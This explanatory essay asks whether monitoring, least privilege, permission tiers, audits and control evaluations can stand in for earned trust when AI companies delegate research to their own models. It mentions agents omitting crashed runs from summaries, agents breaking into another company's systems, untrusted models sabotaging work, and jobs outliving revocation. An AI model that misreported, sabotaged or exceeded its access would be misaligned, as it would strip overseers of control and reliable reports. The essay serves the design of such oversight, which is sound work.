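# Can formal controls replace slowly earned trust when AI companies delegate work to their own AI systems?

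## Trust, control and delegation inside AI companies

AI companies increasingly give research work to their own AI models. For example, a company might finish training a model that can do several days of research without help, and have to decide that week which code the model may access, how much computing power it may use, and whether it may start training runs or edit the software that monitors other models. This is a decision about delegation, which means giving an agent authority to act on someone's behalf within stated limits.

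Most organizations delegate slowly. They give a newcomer small tasks, supervise the work, and assign larger tasks as the newcomer builds a record. This can take years, which is too long for a company that puts each new model to work within weeks. Some researchers and companies therefore want to replace slowly earned trust with formal controls: monitoring, narrow permissions, audits, and tests of the safeguards themselves. Others doubt that controls can replace that trust, or that they can do so alone.

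How far formal controls can replace trust depends partly on the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list properties of a task that affect how freely one can delegate it. One is verifiability, or how hard it is to check the result. A mathematical proof that software can check requires almost no trust in its author, while open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate or intensive oversight. Another is reversibility. A bad email can be fixed while it is still a draft, but not after it is sent. AI research can be hard both to verify and to reverse. A subtle flaw that a model leaves in its successor's training is hard to spot, and hard to undo once other work depends on that successor.

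### What trust is, and what control is

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, and accepts this vulnerability "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other.

Control, unlike trust, consists of measures that limit, monitor or reverse what an agent does, whatever its intentions. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who works smoothly with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. This looks like trust from the outside, but the employee is hardly vulnerable, and she might refuse to cooperate without the manager. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes the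 bearer of bad news, employees can predict his reaction and therefore avoid bringing him bad news.

Their model also shows how control affects a decision to delegate. People delegate when their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they see in the situation. A company that wants to hand more work to an AI model can therefore look for better grounds to trust it, or use controls to make each thing it may do less dangerous. Reviewing the literature in *Distrust*, Latusek (2014) notes that complete control would remove the need for trust. No company has complete control over an agent that works for days on open-ended problems, so some trust is always needed.

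Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence (the other party wishes one well) and integrity (it keeps to principles one accepts). For an AI model, ability is the easiest of these to test. Doubts about the other two correspond roughly to what AI researchers call misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Words like benevolence can arguably apply to software, because the 1995 definition of trust requires only that the trusting party perceive the other as acting with volition. A farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because the weather has no volition. An AI agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal is more like an employee than like the weather in this respect.

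### How hospitals hand over authority

Medical training is a good example of earning trust slowly, because teaching hospitals have written down how it works. In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed that they divide a doctor's work into *entrustable professional activities*, units of practice such as managing patients with cataract, and decide for each unit how much supervision a trainee still needs. Ten Cate and Taylor's *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (2020) describes five levels of supervision. At level 1 the trainee may only watch. At level 2 the trainee acts with a supervisor in the room. At level 3 the supervisor is outside the room but can come quickly, and at level 4 the trainee works alone, with distant supervision at most. At level 5 the trainee supervises others. This is staged delegation, which widens in steps, each with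 a condition for moving up or down.

The level is set for each task, so one person can be at different levels for different tasks. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, a 2020 study of trainee paediatricians, found that by graduation 98% had reached unsupervised practice in newborn care, but only 53% had done so in behavioural and mental health.

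A trainee needs several kinds of evidence to move up. Supervisors watch the trainee at work, discuss cases, and review products such as discharge letters. They also ask about problems that haven't happened yet. For example, ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking what the trainee will do when he or she doesn't know what to do. At the medical school in Utrecht, most of the smaller activities require two recent satisfactory discussions of this kind and two recent satisfactory observations. But counts alone can mislead. Doctors are usually expected to complete 140 supervised colonoscopies before working independently, yet in a study ten Cate and Taylor cite, it took 500 before every trainee reached a 90% success rate. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore treat numbers as a guide and leave the decision to experts, who may need fewer observations if the trainee will still have some supervision afterwards.

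In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) distinguish presumptive trust, based on credentials alone, from initial trust, based on first impressions, and grounded trust, based on accumulated evidence. When a new AI model gets its first assignments, the trust placed in it is close to presumptive, with test results and the conduct of earlier models as its credentials. Gin and colleagues also strongly emphasize humility, which they define as knowing one's limits and asking for help. A supervisor who has left the room depends on the trainee's humility, because often only the trainee knows that something is going wrong.

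A bad outcome can return a trainee to closer supervision. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, it lowers the supervisor's opinion of the trainee's ability, benevolence or integrity, and the next decision starts from that lower opinion. Trust can fall quickly, and Latusek repeats a Dutch saying that it "comes on foot, but leaves on horseback". Ten Cate and Taylor give more mundane reasons for renewed supervision. Permission can expire when a doctor has not practised an activity for some time, and the doctor must then resume it under supervision until trust returns. A change of setting can have the same effect. An obstetrics trainee cleared for complex deliveries at a general hospital may need a supervisor again at a referral centre that takes only the hardest cases. *Approaching Training-Practice Gaps After the Transition* (2022) recommends a check in every new setting, even a brief one.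 By that standard, an AI company would recheck its permissions whenever it brought in a new model or gave an old one a harder job.

The hospital method also has faults. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* (2018) reports no gold standard for when to entrust a task, and says the boundaries between levels are rarely clear. For some interns in *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), formal sign-off had become a "numbers game" and came before they felt ready. Formal controls in AI companies should therefore be compared with a slow process that also makes mistakes and relies partly on paperwork. The slow process has the advantage of giving rare problems time to appear, in front of several people who know the trainee.

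### The four proposed substitutes

The research programme behind the proposed substitutes for trust dates from about 2023 and relies on a distinction between trusted and untrusted models. A trusted model, usually a weaker one, is one its developer judges unable or very unlikely to cause serious harm on purpose. An untrusted model is capable enough that the developer cannot rule out deliberate harm. The newest model, which the company most wants to use, will usually be untrusted.

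In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reviews an untrusted model's actions and refers suspicious ones to people. It is meant to catch harm early, and it takes the place of a supervisor watching the work in person. OpenAI has a system of this general kind for its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A company that uses such a system still has to argue that the reviewing model should be trusted.

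Permission tiers based on least privilege limit how much damage a bad decision can do. Each tier sets an agent's level of access and independence, and the checks that go with it. Least privilege is the security rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs. The tiers replace the months when a newcomer handles only small jobs because nobody knows them yet.

After an untrusted model finishes its work, people or trusted models audit it by examining some of it closely for errors and for sabotage that monitoring missed. A hospital supervisor forms an opinion of a trainee by reading years of charts and letters, and audits would supply the same kind of evidence much faster.

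A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model were trying to cause harm. Hospitals learn how well their supervision copes with a dangerous doctor when they have had one. A control evaluation stages the bad case in advance, and so replaces long experience of things going wrong. It also tests whether everyone else would be safe with a dangerous model, whereas a medical supervisor judges whether the trainee is good enough.

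Companies also collect evidence about the model itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors test how the model behaves under stress rather than check its finished work. OpenAI says each method has limits. In Mayer's terms, these methods mostly provide grounds for trust, although monitoring also serves control.

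Someone then has to put the evidence together and decide. In hospitals, a team makes the formal decisions. *Entrustment with health care tasks* (Jonker, Klasen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a solid process of this kind makes changes in a trainee's responsibility defensible, while day-to-day decisions on the ward sometimes remain unspoken. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

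### Why internal use matters

All of this applies most directly to internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out three stages: research in closed-off environments, then internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and only then release to outsiders. The company's staff may therefore have worked with a model for some time before the public can use it.

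Permissions at such an early stage ought to be revocable, meaning that the company can in practice withdraw them in time to prevent most of the harm. According to a Japanese news report on OpenAI's plan, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the model's output in research jobs stops within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast, but it doesn't include the time someone takes to notice a problem and decide to act on it.

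Internal use also has few outside observers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains AI companies' answers to the non-profit's questions about their safety practices. One company said that outsiders had completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said that some outside tests had come earlier, those on cyberattacks, scheming and the model's knowledge of its own situation. IT Brief UK called OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring a rare look at how a leading developer oversees its agents. Sometimes the public learns about internal models through the press instead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that staff at the two companies worried about unreleased models, and that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerous gap widening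 between the power of AI and human control over it. These opinions may be wrong, but outsiders have little information to check them against.

A model working inside the company that developed it may also have more access than a chatbot that answers customers' questions. This may include access to the company's computing power and code, including code that governs the model's own safeguards or shapes the next model. The effects of its mistakes can continue after the session ends, and so could the effects of deliberate harm.

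OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring, gave users more visibility and control, and restored limited access. In hospital terms, the model went down a level and came part of the way back up. The advance tests were not enough, but because access was limited, OpenAI could learn this at a small scale and stop.

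### Three views

Views on this question fall roughly into three groups. Some people think formal controls can replace slowly earned trust, because a company that assumes the worst about its model and can show that its safeguards would still hold does not need to wait for a long track record. Others think controls work only as part of gradual adoption, because a company has to use the model to learn what its tests miss. A third group thinks controls cannot justify any delegation unless the models are aligned or development slows down, because safeguards that hold against today's model may fail against a more capable one.

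There is at least some evidence on the points in dispute. One is whether control replaces trust or depends on trust in the people and models that run it. Another is how much a model's clean record proves if the model was supervised while building it. A third is whether a company will withdraw a permission it can formally revoke when doing so would stop a month of experiments. Human checking also has to keep up with the work, which becomes harder as AI does more of the research. Because the company that runs the controls also profits from the delegation, someone outside the company may need to be able to verify them.

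## The case that formal controls can stand in for slowly earned trust

The main argument for formal controls is that a company can start delegating to an AI agent before it trusts the agent. By limiting what the agent can do, the company also limits the harm the agent can cause it, without having to know the agent's intentions. A bank manager does something similar with a new teller. She doesn't know whether the teller is honest, so she provides a drawer with a limited amount of cash. The teller can serve customers on the first day, and the bank can lose no more from that drawer than the cash in it.

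This matters most for a new model. The developer can test the model's ability within days, but has little evidence about its benevolence and integrity, the other two grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues named. By the time the developer has gathered that evidence, a newer model may have replaced this one.

### Models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes that companies treat advanced models as insider risks, a term security teams use for people such as employees and contractors whose legitimate access would let them do serious harm. Nadella doesn't assume that models are malicious, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. Companies have handled powerful insiders for decades by establishing who each one is, limiting privileges,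 logging activity and containing the damage. Nadella starts from these methods and sets the problem of alignment aside. In his view the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least".

Nadella's reason is partly that nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rely on it. Engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's output to particular training data or to the numbers inside the model. He concludes that the controls on what a model can reach and do must sit outside the model. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists the seven principles in his essay, including an emergency brake that lets an authorized person stop a model in the middle of a task. Nadella also warns that a company that uses models to watch other models can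 end up with "nested black boxes". He accepts such checks, but wants fixed rules and human controls around them.

The comparison with human insiders is imperfect. A company interviews people before it gives them access, and those who betray it risk their jobs and perhaps prosecution. A model faces nothing equivalent, so the company has to rely more on limiting what the model can do. Many copies of one model can also act at once, all with the same weaknesses.

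Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". That is straightforward for a bank that buys a model from an AI company, but harder for an AI company that uses its own model, because it both supplies the model and has authority over it. The company can let a security team, rather than the researchers who use the model, set the permissions, but both teams still answer to executives who want the research done.

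A month before Nadella's essay, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as a set of behavioural boundaries. The draft runs to 37 pages and will guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The code requires a model, among other things, to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026).

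The code of conduct helps only if the model follows it, whereas the controls in Nadella's essay are supposed to work whatever the model intends. People sometimes group the two because both put human control first. If Microsoft can train its models to fail a task rather than evade a restriction, it will have better grounds to trust them, and its restrictions will have fewer evasion attempts to stop. The company's plans therefore include both trust and control.

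### An expected-loss calculation

Some invented numbers show how much difference a limit can make. Suppose a task is worth $200 to a company, and an agent that does it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss:

1/1,000 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

This is five times what the task is worth, so the company refuses to delegate it. If the company restricts the agent's access so that a failure can cost at most $50,000, the expected loss falls to $50. If it instead keeps the access unchanged and adds monitoring that catches 90% of failures before they do harm, the expected loss falls to $100. Either change makes delegation worthwhile.

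| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of a harmful failure | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Value of task minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$800 |
| Loss capped | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 | $150 |
| 90% of failures caught | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 | $195 |

A company without controls could also wait until it trusted the agent more. But it would need a very long track record to be confident that the chance of failure was below 1 in 5,000, whereas setting a cap might take an afternoon.

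The controls also cost money. In this example, the cap is worth having only if it costs less than $950 per task, and the task is worth delegating only if the cap costs less than $150. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring can make delegating a high-consequence task to an AI agent more expensive than using a human. They would let short, routine, low-stakes tasks skip most of the procedure, because the overhead could exceed the task's value.

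### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the company knows the chance of failure, which it doesn't with a new model. A cap leaves some room for error. With a cap of $50,000, the task is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 1 in 250, so the company's estimate could be too low by a factor of four. With a cap of $200, the company wouldn't need an estimate at all, because even certain failure would cost no more than the task is worth.

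This qualifies the claim that nobody needs to know the agent's intentions. The $50,000 bound holds whatever the agent intends, but whether it is low enough depends on how often the agent will fail, and a model trying to cause harm may fail far more often than 1 time in 1,000. The 90% catch rate is even less reliable, because monitoring that catches 90% of honest mistakes may catch a smaller share of deliberate harm. This is why defenders of this view rely so heavily on control evaluations.

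The example also treats failures as independent. Suppose the company delegates 1,000 of these tasks a day, each with the $50,000 cap. On average, one fails each day, costing $50,000 against $200,000 of value. If failures are independent, five or more will occur in a day about once every nine months. But 1,000 copies of the same model may share a flaw. If they all fail on one day in 1,000, the average daily loss is still $50,000, but the bad day costs $50 million, which could ruin a company that had planned for the average.

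Independence matters for checks as well. Two monitors that each catch 90% of failures will together catch 99% if their misses are unrelated, but still only 90% if they miss the same failures.

Finally, the company must be able to cap the loss. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) show how agents can exceed a limit together while each stays within its own. An agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents, each of which may buy one item, and together they buy two. In the same way, 100 research agents that can each lose $50,000 can together lose $5 million. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared allowance, from which each agent must reserve its part before it acts.

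Some losses have no obvious limit. A company can cap the money or computing power an AI system uses, but it can't recall confidential information once someone has received it, and it can't easily estimate the damage from a flaw in the training of its next model. The calculation supports delegation most strongly where the worst outcome is a wasted budget or a broken copy of some code.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

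The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic account of how to limit such losses in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted least privilege to apply to every program as well as every user. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it makes misuse easier to investigate because fewer programs could have been responsible. They compared it to the military rule of need-to-know.

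In 1975 a programmer could usually work out in advance what access a program needed. An AI agent decides how to do its task as it goes along, and different methods need different access. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records on the company's own machines, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, but the task can be done without the extra access. They therefore want the agent to look first for a good enough plan π that needs only permissions it already has, written *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is the set the agent currently holds. If it finds none, it can ask for more access and explain why.

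Agents often need to look around before they can plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a company first authorize limited exploration and then, once the agent has proposed a plan, decide whether to grant more access. For example, a research agent could read the code of one project before asking to change any of it.

Least privilege already has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) includes a companion report on AI agents that calls it one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government institutes. The companion report cites guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, whose industry ministry tells organizations not to let agents use administrator privileges. None of this is enforceable regulation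 yet, but companies have put parts of it into practice. OpenAI's Codex coding agents, for example, work in isolated environments, with network access off by default and edits confined to the current workspace.

Saltzer and Schroeder also favoured locks that need two keys. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Organizations apply the same idea, called separation of duties, to their procedures. For instance, one employee requests a payment and another approves it, so an employee who wanted to steal would need an accomplice.

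Nadella's version for AI agents is that no model should verify its own work, and no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about that behaviour. An agent that edits training code shouldn't also write the only test of the edit or keep the only record of it. Giving the second job to another copy of the same model would formally separate the duties, but the copies might miss the same errors. A different model or a person is a better checker, although people who approve hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them.

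Tomašev and colleagues add a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which a company delegates a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the task is too subjective to check, or checking it would take too much time or money, the company divides it into smaller parts until each part can be checked with a definite test, such as an automated test of a piece of code. This reduces how much the company has to take on trust. The rule suits engineering better than research. The difficult part of research is often deciding which experiment is worth running, and dividing that decision into smaller ones doesn't make it easier to check.

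### Expiring access and revocation

Employees often keep access they no longer need because nobody remembers to remove it. An expiry date removes that access without anyone having to act. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to get access only when needed and lose it when the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. Agents doing routine work that is easy to undo could keep standing permissions.

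In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat delegation as a contract whose conditions a computer checks each time the agent acts. The conditions might state that access expires in ten seconds or is valid only on secure hardware. Other terms set the scope, such as letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets. They prefer fixed rules to relying on the model's behaviour because agents read untrusted material that can contain hidden instructions.

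Agents also delegate to other agents. Suppose a researcher lets agent A edit a project. Agent A asks agent B to fix one file, and B asks agent C to run a test on that file. Ibrahim and Li require access to narrow at each step, so B can't touch the rest of the project and C can't edit anything. A mistake by C then does limited damage. Tomašev and colleagues have the same rule and would also automatically cut off access along the whole chain when an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour.

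Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that cutting off a chain of delegation is hard because an agent may already have scheduled jobs or passed work to an outside service. Those jobs can continue after the original process ends and its permission expires. In three test runs, Zhu and Wang only cancelled the task or retired the original permission, and an action already scheduled still took effect. In two other runs, the receiving system also refused requests made under the old permission, and the action failed. The tests were small and involved no real outside services, but they show why confirmation that an agent has stopped may not mean that the work it started has stopped too.

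Zhu and Wang's method has three possible answers to whether the authority has ended: yes, no, and impossible to tell. Missing evidence never counts as a yes. The method also avoids stopping work unnecessarily. If agent C works for two researchers and one withdraws permission, C may continue the other's work if that work relies only on the other's permission.

Revocation cannot repair harm already done. In the companion report, Casper and colleagues therefore recommend ways to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop them, with a stopping mechanism that the agent cannot interfere with. A company might not use that mechanism, however, when stopping is expensive.

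### A ladder for a research agent

A company could combine these controls into a ladder of permission tiers. The one below is illustrative, for an agent that does AI research.

| Tier | Entry conditions | Checks | Triggers for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Staff have listed the material the task needs and removed secrets from it | A log of everything the agent opens | Repeated attempts to open other material; a gap in the log |
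| 2. Edit in an isolated copy | The copy has no connection to shared systems, and staff can delete it | Automated tests; a person reviews changes before they leave the copy | A hidden or unexplained change; an attempt to reach outside the copy |
| 3. Run small experiments | A hard limit on computing power, shared by all agents; safeguards have held in a control evaluation | A trusted model monitors each run; staff audit a random sample | An attempt to exceed the limit; a misreported result; a monitoring failure |
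| 4. Change shared systems with a second approval | Staff have rehearsed undoing this kind of change; the approver did not request the work | Approval before each change; access expires afterwards; later audit | A change that staff cannot undo; approvals without real review; a new version of the model |

One task can pass through all four tiers. Suppose a training run is slower than it should be. The agent reads the logs at tier 1, writes a possible fix in a copy of the code at tier 2, and tries it on a small run at tier 3. If the fix works, a second person approves it and the agent applies it to the shared code at tier 4. Its access to the shared code then ends, and the next task starts at tier 1.

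Most of the entry conditions concern the controls rather than the agent, unlike those for a hospital trainee. The company mainly checks whether the budget has a hard limit, whether the safeguards worked when tested, and whether staff can undo a change. In principle, a model could reach tier 4 on its first day. It could also move down for reasons unrelated to its behavior, such as a broken monitoring system.

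The argument for replacing trust with formal controls is strongest at tiers 2 and 3, where the company can delete the copy or would lose only a fixed amount of computing power. Tier 1 is less safe than it looks because the agent might disclose what it reads, and nobody can reverse a disclosure. At tier 4, the possible loss may have no clear cap, so the company depends on the second approver noticing a problem and on undoing the change in time.

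Existing proposals usually don't adopt this ladder in its pure form. Tomašev and colleagues would cap the value of low-trust agents' transactions and make oversight mandatory for them, but mostly leave agents with good reputations alone. Casper and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services approach in which systems start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose some autonomy after a security event. The companion report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". In these proposals, controls allow delegation to begin early, but an agent still needs a good record to get more freedom. This supports the claim that controls can replace trust at the start, but leaves open whether they can replace it throughout.

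### Delegation that would happen anyway

Competition is another argument for formal controls. If rival companies are using their newest models for research, a company that waits a year to trust its own will fall behind, so it probably won't wait. Without quick formal controls, busy researchers would informally give agents whatever access gets the job done. On this view, a process that expands an agent's access in stages over a few days is better than a more careful one that everyone ignores.

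Informal delegation seems to happen already. Nadella notes that companies give models their most sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions", even though nobody can fully explain the models' behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite Huawei Cloud's security advice to users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". The temptation to delegate informally is clear, but neither source shows that a leading AI company would delegate recklessly if it had no formal route.

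The argument that delegation is inevitable is more convincing from people who don't control whether it happens. A security team that cannot stop its colleagues from using agents has good reason to offer them a safer way to do it, and a regulator might reason similarly. But a company's executives decide whether the company delegates, so when they call delegation inevitable, they are partly describing their own choice.

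Controls may also increase delegation. To continue with invented numbers, suppose researchers informally delegate 10 tasks a day, each with an expected loss of $1,000, for a total of $10,000. The company introduces the $50,000 cap, and the researchers delegate 500 tasks a day because each one is now safe enough. The expected loss per task falls to $50, but the total rises to $25,000. The company is still much better off, since the 500 tasks are worth $100,000. People outside the company who would bear part of the loss but receive none of the $100,000 could be worse off.

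## The case that controls work only as part of gradual adoption

A company that writes rules for moving an agent to a lower permission tier has to know which failures to look for. Some people think it learns this mainly by using the agent gradually. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents a prominent version of this view. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

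Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't call AI "normal" to suggest that it is minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that the word doesn't mean "mundane or predictable" either. They separate the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the development of products and from people's decisions to use them. Each happens at its own speed, and adoption is slow, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people and organizations to stay mostly in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

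On this view, an organization develops controls such as monitoring, auditing and narrow access as it adopts a technology. Adoption proceeds about as fast as the organization learns where the technology fails. The organization bases its controls on those failures, and any control it installs before it knows them is guesswork.

### How errors become procedures

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to summarize training experiments, and a researcher checks every summary. After three weeks she notices that the agent leaves out runs that crashed, which makes an unstable method look better than it is. Nobody had thought to forbid this. The team makes a rule that each summary must account for every run, and writes a short program to count the runs. After the counts have matched for two months, the researcher starts checking one summary in ten, and the company gives the agent more experiments. Some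 of these use different hardware, where the agent makes a new kind of mistake, and the process starts again.

The counting program is a formal control, and a cheap one. But nobody would have written it on the first day.

Self-driving taxis went through a longer version of this process. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) recounts how Waymo began with safety drivers in a marked-off part of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was predictably sunny. The cars were reliable enough to drive there, and they collected data that simulators couldn't supply. Waymo used the data to train better models for harder conditions. It spent over a decade on the technology before opening the driverless service to the public. By June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads.

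Waymo set the boundary of its first service area before it knew every way the cars could fail. This suggests that early controls are only partly guesses. A cap on computing power limits the damage even from failures that nobody has imagined. Monitoring depends more on experience, since someone has to decide what counts as suspicious. A control evaluation can supply some of that experience early, but only for the failures its designers think to stage.

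An organization can also draw on others' experience. The rule of least privilege is fifty years old, so a company that applies it to a new model benefits from long practice with ordinary software.

### Who pays for unreliable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor think business incentives favour gradual adoption, because unreliable systems are costly to run. Suppose a task is worth $200 to a company and each failure costs $2,000 to find and repair. On average, an agent that fails 1 time in 20 earns the company $100 per task, while one that fails 1 time in 8 loses it $50. The company then has a reason to keep people checking the second agent's work or to wait for a better agent.

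An average success rate can hide how much checking an agent's work needs. If an agent gets nine tasks in ten right and nobody can predict which one it will get wrong, someone has to check all ten. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), at Harvard, describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Narayanan also says, in slides based on the 2025 essay, that we can't learn from tests of a model whether the products built on it are useful.

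The incentive is strongest when a company's errors soon harm the company itself. It is weaker when they harm outsiders or the damage takes a year to appear. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede part of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Writing in September, after incidents that included OpenAI agents breaking into another company's systems in July, they say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had given too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies organize themselves.

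Kapoor and Narayanan also say that known control methods would have prevented the July break-in. If so, OpenAI needed a stronger reason to use an existing control and didn't need the failure to discover one. This fits the case for formal controls at least as well as the case for gradual adoption, although they add that more capable agents will need new methods as well as old ones.

### More code, fewer extra releases

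Better evidence supports the claim that organizations set the pace. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then measured how output changed at each stage, from lines of code to finished releases.

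The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write code while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents work alone on a task and return the result. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the project after other people review them.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
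|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files edited | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no figure |

In total, the tools raised coding activity, measured in commits, by about 180%, but releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because autonomous agents can't publish releases, so they have no figure in the last row. Excluding those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

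Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further work, such as review, that people have to do. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the constants to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. At that value, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files edited, and the measured figure was 1.51. Even if *A* were infinite, the formula would give only 1.59, so unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by 59%, as long as people did no more work there than before.

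Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. Interactive agents have already raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than it predicts, probably because they also help with the later stages. The gap between code and releases may therefore narrow as AI takes over more of the process.

For now, the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers attribute the gap to human processes that stayed the same while the tools improved. The study is weaker evidence about controls, because it measures how much work gets through the human stages but not what stops the rest. Reviewers may be finding errors and learning from them. They may also be short of time, or some of the extra code may not be worth releasing. The reason matters to a manager who wants to speed things up. Eastwood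 suggests using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals, but some of that red tape may exist because of an earlier failure.

The study also leaves out software that companies build only for themselves, which includes much of the code an AI company uses for research. A training script doesn't need an app store or a customer, and its author can use it as soon as it runs. The late stages at which the gains shrank may therefore be short or missing in an AI company. Limited computing power or a shortage of people who can tell which experiments are worth running could still hold the work back.

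### The 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, while announcing a research organization called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome such limits and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, centred on resilience, with alignment as only one part.

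Kapoor and colleagues also say they take seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Most tests of progress towards it use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly at those. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

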